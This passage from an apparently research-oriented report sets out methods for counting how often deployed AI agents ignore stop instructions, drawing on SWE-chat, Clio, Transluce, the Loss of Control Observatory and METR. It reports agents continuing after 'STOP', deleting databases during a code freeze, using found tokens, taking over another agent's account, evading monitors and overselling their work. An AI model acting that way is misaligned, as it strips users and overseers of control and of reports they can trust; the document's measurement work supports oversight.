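| Liu and colleagues | Not collected | None described | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Removed | None described | No |

Tang and colleagues come closest to describing what happened next, because they recorded whether each episode was resolved. They could see a resolution in only 9% of episodes, and in 91% of those the user had to correct the agent explicitly. Where they saw no resolution, the agent may have fixed the problem without saying so, the developer may have fixed it by hand, or it may have remained. A study of stops would face the same difficulty whenever the log ends soon after the signal.

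SWE-chat is the best place to start. If Claude Code accounts for the same share of prompts as of sessions, the dataset contains roughly 7,000 interruptions. A researcher could draw 500 at random, read the turn that followed each one, and record whether the user had told the agent to drop some work and whether it did more of that work anyway. The researcher could also search for typed messages that reached the agent during a turn, when the model could either stop or continue.

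Baumann and colleagues report that a team at Transluce, an AI research group, searched the SWE-chat transcripts for related behaviour and found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions and agents overstating their success in 1.8%. Neither behaviour is a response to being told to stop, but detecting them required looking at what the agent did as well as what the user typed.

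## Counting without reading the transcripts

The SWE-chat transcripts are public, but the companies that run the models hold far more sessions, and privacy rules keep most of their staff from reading them. A company can have a model read the sessions and show its staff only totals. This works well for common events, but ignored halts are probably rare. For rare events, the privacy protections or the model's mistakes can introduce errors larger than the true count.

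### How Clio works

Anthropic's tool for this is called Clio. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works in five steps:

1. An analyst takes a sample of conversations, and can use a text search or a model to narrow it to one subject.
2. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences and without identifying details. Ordinary code computes simple attributes such as the number of turns.
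3. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
4. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a further model check removes any group whose description contains private information.

Analysts see only the groups that remain. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a model that rated privacy found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

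If Clio processed the file migration, an analyst might see it as one of several hundred conversations under a title like "Move files between servers". The summary would probably leave out the administrator's "stop", so the halt would not affect the grouping.

### Why rare events disappear

Suppose a million sessions include 60 in which an agent kept working after being told to stop, spread evenly over 20 kinds of task. If Clio groups the sessions by task, each group has three such cases among thousands of ordinary ones, and no group's title mentions them.

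Grouping sessions by how the agent responded to a halt would bring the 60 cases together, but they could still fall below the minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that Clio would remove. With a minimum of 50, Clio would keep the group in the full data but remove it from a random half of the sessions, which would contain only about 30 cases. Anthropic still applied minimums in its 2026 study of agents, requiring each group to have enough separate tool calls and enough separate customers.

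Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns" and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

Counting doesn't require grouping conversations, though. Clio can also have a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, which is how Anthropic found conversations about the 2024 US elections. A provider could ask whether the user told the agent to stop before the task was done, and publish one total. It could also follow Anthropic's arrangement for safety investigations, in which Clio runs without minimum group sizes and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Those staff could count rare cases and release only the total.

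The count also depends on how conversations are sampled. In some runs, Anthropic sampled the model's outputs and kept each conversation only up to the sampled output. Like sampling by tool call, this over-represents long conversations, and it also cuts off any later halt. Sampling whole conversations avoids both problems.

The published accuracy figures don't show how well the method would detect halts. Staff read 200 conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. If one session in 1,000 contained an ignored halt, a random sample of 200 would have an 18% chance of including at least one. Most often, the faulty summaries left out some of the user's requests in long conversations on several topics, and they could as easily leave out a "stop" halfway through a long session.

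Clio also recovered the topics of about 19,500 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy. Those conversations covered 20 broad topics, so the test is only weak evidence of how well Clio can find one short message in a long transcript.

### Formal privacy guarantees and the noise they add

Clio's privacy depends largely on models following instructions to leave out personal details, and it offers no mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy does offer one, by adding random noise to whatever the provider publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system from Google Research that summarises chatbot conversations this way. The guarantee is:

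*Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ*

Here x is the set of records, and x′ is the same set with one record added or removed. M is the procedure that turns the records into published output, including its random noise. E is any set of possible outputs, and Pr means probability. ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the output. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so adding or removing a record can't make any output more than about 2.7 times as likely. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit, and is zero in the strictest version.

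Urania adds noise when it groups conversations and again when it measures each group's size, and it skips groups whose noisy size falls below a cut-off. The model that describes the remaining groups sees only keywords from a fixed list. Noise can occasionally push an empty group over the cut-off, and Urania then gives it random keywords. The description of a small group may therefore refer to something that never happened, and a real group of similar size may be missing from the output.

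Urania treats each conversation as a separate record, so its guarantee protects individual conversations, not people. For someone with 20 conversations, the limit weakens from e^1 to e^20, or about 485 million, which is no real protection. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that a user with several conversations can affect both the grouping and several of the published group statistics.

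To protect a person, the noise has to be large enough to hide everything that person contributed. For a simple count, a provider can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

*b = Δ ÷ ε*
*standard deviation = √2 × b*

Δ (capital delta) is the most that one user can change the count, and b sets the spread of the noise. If each user can contribute up to 20 events and ε = 1, then b is 20 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 28. About 95% of the time, the noise is between −60 and +60.

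The table applies this noise to the two invented deployments from the first section, assuming the provider publishes each count separately at ε = 1.

| Count | True value | Usual range of the published value |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant, halt occasions | 8,000 | 7,940 to 8,060 |
| Coding assistant, continuations | 120 | 60 to 180 |
| Records agent, halt occasions | 200 | 140 to 260 |
| Records agent, conflicts | 20 | −40 to 80 |

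The noise hardly affects the first count but makes the last one useless.

A provider can reduce the noise by counting users who had at least one conflict. Each user then changes the count by at most one, and the standard deviation falls to 1.4. However, a user with 20 conflicts counts the same as a user with one.

A series of counts is harder to protect than a single count because the ε values of separate releases add up. If a provider wants a total of ε = 1 for a year of monthly counts, each month gets ε = 1/12. With up to 20 events per user each month, the standard deviation of every monthly count rises to about 339. It stays at 28 if the limit of 20 events covers the whole year, but the counts then leave out the later halts of the heaviest users.

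### When most of the flags are wrong

Even without noise, the count depends on how accurately a model judges each session. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other sessions that it does not flag.

Suppose one session in 1,000 contains an ignored halt, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 sessions, the results would be:

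| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored halt | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No ignored halt | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The model flags about 1.1% of sessions, which is 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of its flags are correct. Sessions without an ignored halt are so common that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more flags than the real cases do.

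If the provider knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can work back to the true rate. Let F be the share of sessions flagged, T the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged sessions are the real cases that the model caught plus its false alarms:

*F = T × Se + (1 − T) × (1 − Sp)*

Solving for T gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who described it for medical screening in 1978:

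*T = (F + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)*

With the figures above, T = (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, which is the correct rate of one in 1,000.

The correction fails if the provider is even slightly wrong about specificity. In the next table the model still flags 1.089% of sessions, but the provider assumes different values for the model's accuracy.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
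|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 98.9% | −0.01% |

An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity barely changes the estimated rate, but an error of a tenth of a point in specificity either doubles it or makes it negative, which is impossible. Staff would have to check about 38,000 sessions by hand to know the specificity to within a tenth of a point, and the method is supposed to avoid that kind of reading.

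### Filtering before the model judges

The easiest improvement is to have ordinary code remove most sessions before a model judges any. A session can contain an ignored halt only if a halt reached the agent, and a log with the fields described earlier shows when one did. For typed stops, the code can keep only the sessions in which a user's message arrived during a turn.

Suppose such a filter keeps 5,000 of the 100,000 sessions, including 95 of the 100 real cases. With the same accuracy as before, the model flags about 86 of the 95 and raises about 49 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct rises from 8% to about 64%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity now shifts the corrected count by five or six cases instead of 100 or more.

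The improvement will be smaller in practice because the remaining sessions are harder to classify. Most contain a message that changed the agent's work, and the model has to distinguish "stop" from "stop using tabs". If specificity among these sessions fell to 95%, about 26% of the flags would be correct, which is still three times the original figure.

Filtering also saves money. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81, but they assumed an average of only 1,000 tokens each. If agent sessions averaged 200,000 tokens, reading 100,000 of them at the same 2024 prices would cost about $5,000, while reading only the 5% left after filtering would cost about $250.

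A filter based on events is safer than a search for the word "stop", which would miss "that's enough" and most messages in other languages. Neither would find a standing freeze, because no message arrives when the agent breaks it. Freezes need a separate search, such as one for sessions where the system prompt names a protected system and the agent later changes it.

### Checking the model's labels

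Some users will agree to let staff read their sessions, and a provider learns more from reading flagged sessions than random ones. In the unfiltered example, 200 random sessions would probably contain no ignored halts. If staff read 200 of the 1,089 flagged sessions instead, they might find 17 real cases, or 8.5%, which implies about 93 real cases among all the flagged sessions. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 103, with a range of about 65 to 160. The true number is 100, and the calculation doesn't use specificity.

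But volunteers may differ from other users. If they halt their agents more often, a larger share of the flags in their sessions will be correct, and the estimate for everyone else will be too high. Anthropic checked its 2026 labels against internal data where it could, which raises the same problem because its staff probably don't use agents quite the way customers do.

The cases the model missed are all in the unflagged sessions. In the example, there are ten among 98,911, so a reader would have to go through nearly 10,000 sessions on average to find one. It is easier to plant known cases, as a stop drill does to test a log. The provider mixes 200 staged sessions, in which an agent ignores a halt, into real traffic and counts how many the system flags. If it flags 180, the sensitivity is 90%, with a range of about 85% to 93%.

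The planted sessions should go through both the filter and the model, since either can miss cases. They should also include near misses, such as a session in which an agent received "stop" and made one last call to report its progress.

Anthropic tested part of Clio in a similar way. Staff and models inserted invented personal details into some group descriptions that had contained nothing private. The model that checks for private information classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly. Editing real material is better than writing whole sessions from scratch, because the planted cases then look more like the traffic around them. Planted halts will probably still be clearer than real ones, so the measured sensitivity should be treated as a best case.

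### Allowing for repeat users

A standard margin of error assumes that sessions are independent. But one person's sessions often share the same instructions, habits and type of work, so an agent that ignores a halt in one of them may do so again in the next. A common adjustment is the design effect:

*D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

In this formula, m is the number of sessions per user, and ρ (rho) measures how alike one user's sessions are, from 0 (no more alike than sessions from different users) to 1 (identical). If 5,000 users have 20 sessions each and ρ is 0.1, D is 2.9. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of D, or about 1.7, so a count of 100 cases would have a range of 67 to 133 instead of 80 to 120.

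When some users have far more sessions than others, resampling is more reliable. The analyst draws 5,000 users at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate from all of their sessions. After doing this 1,000 times, the analyst reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

### Finding no cases

A provider that finds no ignored halts can still put an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is T, the chance of finding no cases in n independent sessions is (1 − T)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for T gives an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a provider finds no cases in 3,000 sessions, the rate is probably below 0.1%. At 0.1%, ten million sessions could contain 10,000 ignored halts.

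The rule assumes that the search found every case and that the sessions are independent. With a sensitivity of 50%, the limit doubles to 0.2%. With a design effect of 2.9, the 3,000 sessions are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones, so the limit is 0.29% even with perfect sensitivity.

The rule doesn't apply when privacy protections have hidden the result. If a provider removes groups of fewer than 50 and a report on 3,000 sessions shows no group for ignored halts, there could still have been up to 49, or 1.6% of sessions. With differential privacy, even a published zero may hide a few dozen cases. Providers should distinguish "none found" from "too few to show".

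### Transluce's measurement of rare misconduct

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the search of SWE-chat mentioned earlier, is a recent example of using a model to judge rare behaviour in real sessions. Transluce searched about 8,600 sessions, including some from its own use of coding agents, for two kinds of behaviour. "Overselling" means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the work without the user's permission. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using a written rubric for each behaviour, and marked some cases as severe because of their consequences or how blatant they were.

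| Behaviour | Sessions | All cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Overselling, SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Monitor evasion, Transluce's own sessions | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, Transluce's own sessions | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The researchers tried each rubric on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the severe flags and compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against every severe flag and could overturn it, but it couldn't add severe flags and didn't review the milder ones. The judge also had to resolve doubts about severity in the agent's favour. These choices make the method more likely to miss severe cases than a single reading would be.

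The study doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, which matters much more for the severe cases than for overselling as a whole. If sensitivity were 90%, the corrected rate of severe monitor evasion would be 1.6% at a specificity of 99.5%, 1.0% at 99% and below zero at 98%. Across the same specificities, the corrected rate of all overselling would stay between 37% and 38%.

Transluce's own sessions offer some evidence that the judge rarely raises false alarms. It flagged severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions, after rounding, which means at most one case and so at most one false alarm. At the same error rate, false alarms would explain only one or two of the roughly 95 severe cases in SWE-chat. But the judge has nothing to flag when a session contains no check on the agent's work, so if Transluce's sessions had fewer such checks, they were less likely to produce false alarms.

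One user also accounts for 41 of the severe cases, possibly because that user's projects had detailed review rules for agents to break. Without those cases, the rate would be a little over 1%. This concentration also makes the margin of error much wider. The square root of the sum of each user's squared number of cases gives a standard error of about 42 cases, compared with about ten if sessions were independent. That widens the margin on the 1.9% rate from 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. The formula is rough and ignores how many sessions each user had, but it shows that the number of sessions is a poor guide to precision when one person accounts for almost half the cases.

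Neither category covers ignored stops. The monitor-evasion rubric concerns checks on the agent's work, while a user's "stop" is an order to end that work. The rubric mentions "blatant disobedience", but only as a sign of severity once the judge has found evasion. The table shows how a judge using each rubric would probably treat an agent that carried on after being told to stop.

| What the agent did after "stop" | Overselling | Monitor evasion |
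|---|---|---|
| Carried on and said so | No | No |
| Carried on but reported that it had stopped | Probably | No |
| Carried on and skipped a required review in order to finish | Only if it misreported the review | Yes |

A third rubric could cover whether the agent began new work on the task after receiving a halt. Transluce's judge marks a case as a "tough call" when the evidence for and against the behaviour is about equally strong. A count of halts could use the same label and report totals with and without those cases. The denominator would need more care. Transluce points out that many sessions have no review process to evade, so its rates per session don't show how often agents evade a check when they meet one. A count of ignored halts would have the same gap as Tang and colleagues' data unless the judge also recorded obeyed halts.

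## What incident reports can establish

When an agent stops as told, nobody has anything to report. Collections of incident reports therefore include instructions to stop that agents ignored but omit those they obeyed, as do the developers' complaints that Tang and colleagues studied.

An ignored halt also has to reach the collection. Someone has to notice it, understand what happened and publish it, and the people who keep the list have to find the post and believe it. If r is the chance that a continuation gets through all these steps, the expected number of reports is:

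*R = H × c × p × r*

Each row of this invented table produces ten reports.

| Conflicts (H × c) | Share in which the agent carries on (p) | Continuations | Share reported (r) | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 10 |

Someone who knows only the number of reports can't tell these rows apart, although the number of conflicts differs by a factor of 1,000. Trends in reports can also mislead. If conflicts triple while p halves, reports rise by half even though agents have become more obedient.

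An incident report can establish that a behaviour happens. One authentic case of an agent working in someone's inbox and ignoring an instruction to stop shows that models can do this outside artificial puzzles. Reports can also show which kind of halt failed, what the agent did next and what finally stopped it.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects such cases from the social network X through its Loss of Control Observatory, a project with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the results for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

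The researchers looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be misaligned without being covert, so an agent that openly disregards an instruction qualifies. They searched for posts that mentioned AI together with a word for scheming or an expression of shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. One language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence.

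| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports, with a score of 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 | 78% |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't say how many of the 698 incidents involved an agent that kept going after someone tried to stop it, but their examples include several. One agent published malicious packages to npm, a public library of code, and went on acting after its user told it to stop. Another ignored repeated stop commands and signed up for an email service instead of fetching a verification code. After its operator revoked a third agent's access to the chat service Discord, it took over another agent's account and kept posting, so revoking credentials may not be enough to stop an agent.

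We can't estimate a proportion from these examples, because the researchers chose them to illustrate different behaviours. But a rough count should be possible, because the software that merges duplicates already tags posts that mention ignored instructions. A coder could read those posts and pick out the ones where the instruction was to stop.

### How far to trust the count

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was slightly higher, at 0.77.

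That is a respectable result, but it is weak evidence about the rate of false alarms. The researchers picked the 52 posts partly to include an example of each behaviour they had found, but in the full set only about one screened post in 205 scored 5 or more. If Opus wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 credible reports would be false, and a test on 52 posts could easily miss an error rate that low.

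The cut-off matters even more. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. A cut-off of 6 would leave 182 incidents. Only one incident scored 8 and none scored 9.

Duplicates cause smaller errors. The software had grouped five posts about Replit, a company whose agent writes and runs software, but the reviewers split them into five incidents because the dates were far apart. Two of the posts seem to describe the same deleted database, two describe the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several companies' agents, so two events appear to have been counted as five. The database deletion also happened in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few such mistakes would hardly change the total of 698, but the reviewers only checked groups of three or more posts, so there could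 be more among the pairs they didn't check.

Some screenshots may also be fake. The scoring instructions penalise jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some inauthentic reports probably remain. They also find it hard to distinguish scheming from malfunction. This is less of a problem for counting ignored halts, because an agent that continues after being told to stop counts whatever the cause.

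### What the rise in incidents shows

Between the first and last months of the study, incidents rose 4.9-fold while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold.

| | 12 October to 12 November | 9 February to 12 March | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts past the first screening | 31,159 | about 53,450 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

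The rise is far too large to be chance, and people posting more about AI in general can't explain all of it, but growth in the use of agents could. Whether incidents became more frequent per unit of use depends on how much agent use grew over those five months, and there is no public measure of that. If use doubled, incidents per unit of use rose about 2.5-fold. If it grew fivefold, the rate was roughly flat, and if it grew tenfold, the rate halved. Growth on that scale is plausible, given that Claude Code alone doubled its users between January and mid-February.

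The mix of posts may also have changed. A post about a chatbot's false answer is likely to score low, because the scoring instructions treat ordinary errors as noise. A post about an agent that deleted a folder against its user's instructions scores higher, because the user can include a picture of the log. As people moved from chatbots to agents, a growing share of their complaints would have met the standard for credible evidence even if no model had become less obedient. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use and changes in reporting among the possible causes, and say that measuring models' propensity to scheme would require data on interactions where a model could have schemed but didn't.

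Later totals have the same weakness. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July, almost twice the June figure. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a page on a news aggregator, gives the July figure as 306, up 93.67%, which implies about 158 in June.

The original study recorded 319 incidents from 9 February to 12 March, or 10.0 a day. The rate was 5.3 a day in June and 9.9 in July. If the Observatory's method stayed the same, the near-doubling in July returned the rate to about its late-winter level. Readers who saw only the June and July figures would probably assume a steady climb.

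The total number of incidents is also unclear. Daily News reports 1,664 by August, apparently since the project began, while Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 in 2026 alone. The difference affects any monthly average, because the study had already counted incidents from the last months of 2025.

Eastern Eye reports that most of the people who posted this year's cases were software developers using AI at work. The Observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to post about problems, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). If an insurance company's agent ignores a halt overnight, the incident is unlikely to be posted on X, because there may be nobody watching and the company would want to keep it private.

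Many of the counted cases don't involve halts. In one, an OpenClaw agent got its user into a full gym class by removing another member from the waiting list. The user hadn't asked for this and didn't know about it, but nobody had told the agent to stop.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, lists 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention.

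| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and after a quick review it kept the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting. It believes most of the 24 published incidents happened in real use. Anthropic accounts for 21 of those 24, which may reflect how much the company publishes more than how its models behave, since a developer that disclosed nothing would have no incidents on record.

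The catalogue grew out of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and private information. METR let each company withdraw without public notice and remove information about itself from the report. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

The catalogue grades each incident on two scales, overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the bounds of the task, the middle tiers involve getting past routine security or monitoring, and the top tier involves resisting an active human investigation or an effort to shut the agent down.

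METR gives no count for the top tier in its summary, but its findings imply that the number is zero. METR reports that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, and that surviving a high-priority shutdown effort appears well beyond the agents' observed capabilities. Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review.

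Agents may have ignored some halts even if no incident reached the top tier of METR's scale. If an agent ignores three typed messages and its user then kills the process, the incident would probably rank low because the shutdown worked, but it would still be a continuation. The scale helps judge whether people could regain control of an agent, whereas p concerns what happens before anyone has to force the agent to stop.

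### Three cases put through the four questions

News stories about agents that destroy data rarely make clear whether the agent disobeyed or made a mistake. The questions used earlier to decide which stops count can help distinguish the two, if the account is detailed enough.

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent with access to Summer Yue's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages. Shaffer Shane and colleagues record that it ignored several "STOP" commands and later acknowledged that it had violated her instructions. A halt signal arrived while the work was unfinished, and the agent could still act, since it went on deleting. It is less certain that the agent received the commands in time, because an agent that read them from a queue after its turn ended would have made the same acknowledgement. The case is therefore a probable conflict, and a log showing which request first contained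 "STOP" would settle whether it was one. The repeated commands count as one halt occasion.

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database with more than 1,200 records about executives during a standing code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The freeze conflicted with the agent's work, but the agent could clearly still act. If the freeze was still in the model's context when it chose the deletion, the agent carried on despite the conflict.

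In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database and the backups stored with it. The Blaze's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* quotes the account that PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task, found an access token and used it to delete a storage volume. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them.

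The PocketOS agent broke a rule about how to do its work and caused serious harm, but nobody in that account told it to stop, so the coding ends at the first question. The rule, which banned destructive commands, isn't a standing freeze because the agent could have obeyed it and still finished the job, for instance by asking Crane for the right credentials. A code freeze would have required the agent to leave any work that changes the software until the freeze ended.

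| Case | Halt signal? | Task unfinished? | Received? | Could still act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, emails | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probable conflict; the agent carried on |
| Replit, code freeze | Yes, in advance | Yes | Only if still in context | Yes | Conflict if received; the agent carried on |
| PocketOS, database | No | | | | Harmful error |

Of the three cases, the one with the clearest conflict probably did the least damage, while the one with no conflict took down a company's service. Journalists have good reason to prefer damaging failures, so a list built from news stories will tend to over-represent errors like the one at PocketOS and miss cases where an agent ignored an instruction to stop but only wasted a few minutes of someone's time.

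The Blaze also reports a "defiance rate" of less than 1% for most AI agents. The article bases this figure on earlier studies of whether models would disobey or subvert their owners, not on records from deployed agents, so it can't serve as a value for p.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could in principle fill some of these gaps, since it wouldn't depend on who uses X or what journalists find interesting. But existing laws mostly define a reportable incident by the harm it causes.

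The EU AI Act requires reports of incidents that lead to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must report these incidents once those rules apply to them, and so must developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Shaffer Shane and colleagues put the deadlines at 2 to 15 days, which they consider too slow for an emergency.

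California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

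The table applies these definitions to four possible outcomes of a halt.

| Outcome | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops when told | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| The agent ignores the halt and deletes a user's emails | Very unlikely | Not reportable |
| The agent ignores the halt and someone dies as a result | Reportable if the system or model is covered | Reportable if it amounts to loss of control of a covered model |
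| The agent hides from its developer that it is still working | Only if one of the listed harms follows | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Neither law would produce a count of the stop instructions that agents ignore, let alone those they obey. The OpenClaw case would almost certainly fall outside both laws. The Replit and PocketOS deletions come closer to being covered, because a lost database could count as serious harm to property, but the EU duty would still depend on whether the Act covered the system or model involved.

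*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss of control by two criteria that a broader definition might use: severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The two laws rely mainly on severity. A rule that also considered persistence could cover an agent that ignored repeated orders to stop, even if it had not yet done much damage.

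Even that rule would miss halts that the agent obeyed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare early warning signs in AI with near misses in aviation, which airlines report even though nobody was hurt. Some obeyed halts would qualify as near misses, such as when an agent stops one step before deleting a database. Stopping an agent because it is slow is not a near miss, but those halts belong in the denominator too. To count them, regulators would have to ask companies for routine totals of halts and agent hours, which is a separate duty from reporting incidents.

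### Estimating the cases that nobody listed

Capture–recapture can estimate how many incidents are missing from two incomplete lists. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the whole population they marked.

Suppose one group lists 60 ignored halts from social media, another lists 40 from support tickets that companies have published, and eight appear on both lists. The first list then contains eight of the 40 on the second, or 20%. If it contains 20% of all ignored halts as well, the total is 60 ÷ 0.2 = 300. In general:

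*N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m*

N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases on each list, and m is the number on both. The two lists together contain 92 different cases, so the estimate of 300 implies that 208 others are on neither list. Because only eight cases appear on both lists, chance alone puts the range at roughly 170 to 530.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other, but a widely publicized case is likely to be on both. The OpenClaw email case produced 112 of the 895 credible reports in the X study, while the other 697 incidents averaged about 1.1 reports each. Anyone compiling a second list would almost certainly find the email case too.

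In the next example, 20 ignored halts attract wide attention and 700 don't. The lists have the same lengths and the same number of matches as before.

| | Well-known cases | Obscure cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 700 | 720 |
| On the first list | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| On the second list | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| On both lists | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Estimate from the formula | 20 | 700 | 300 |

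Six of the eight matches are well-known cases, which makes the lists look far more complete than they are. The estimate of 300 is less than half the true total of 720.

Estimating the two groups separately and adding the results gives the right answer here, but the estimate for obscure cases depends on only two matches. With one match it would be 1,400, and with three it would be about 470. The method also misses cases that could not have appeared on either list, such as an ignored halt inside a company that publishes nothing. Including them would raise the total further.

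Other problems push the estimate up. If the compilers failed to recognise two of the eight matches because the descriptions differed, the estimate would be 60 × 40 ÷ 6 = 400. Lists that cover different subjects also share few cases, and the formula gives a high total when the overlap is small.

This second problem would affect combining the Observatory with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on news stories. Atherton reports in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, while the Observatory recorded about 464 in June and July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the database, but the database covers all kinds of AI harms, most of which fall outside the Observatory's scope. Before combining the two, a researcher would have to identify the ignored halts in each,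 using the same coding rules and date range.

The lists must also use the same definition of an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a monitor based on news articles. The monitor lists the Observatory's July total of more than 300 cases as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

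## What to ask the people who run agents

If a company publishes neither logs nor incident reports, a researcher can still ask its staff about the times they stopped an agent. Staff can also explain why they stopped it, which logs seldom record.

An agent's log doesn't always make clear that someone stopped it. An operator can revoke the agent's password, close the laptop it runs on or take the whole application offline, and the log will show an error or just end. Such methods may be common. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a survey by Salt Labs, part of a security company, in which only 17.5% of respondents could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved. Most could intervene only manually or by taking the application offline.

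When operators consider stopping an agent but decide not to, they leave no record. Asking them about these cases helps show whether a low count of stops means they were satisfied or reluctant to interrupt.

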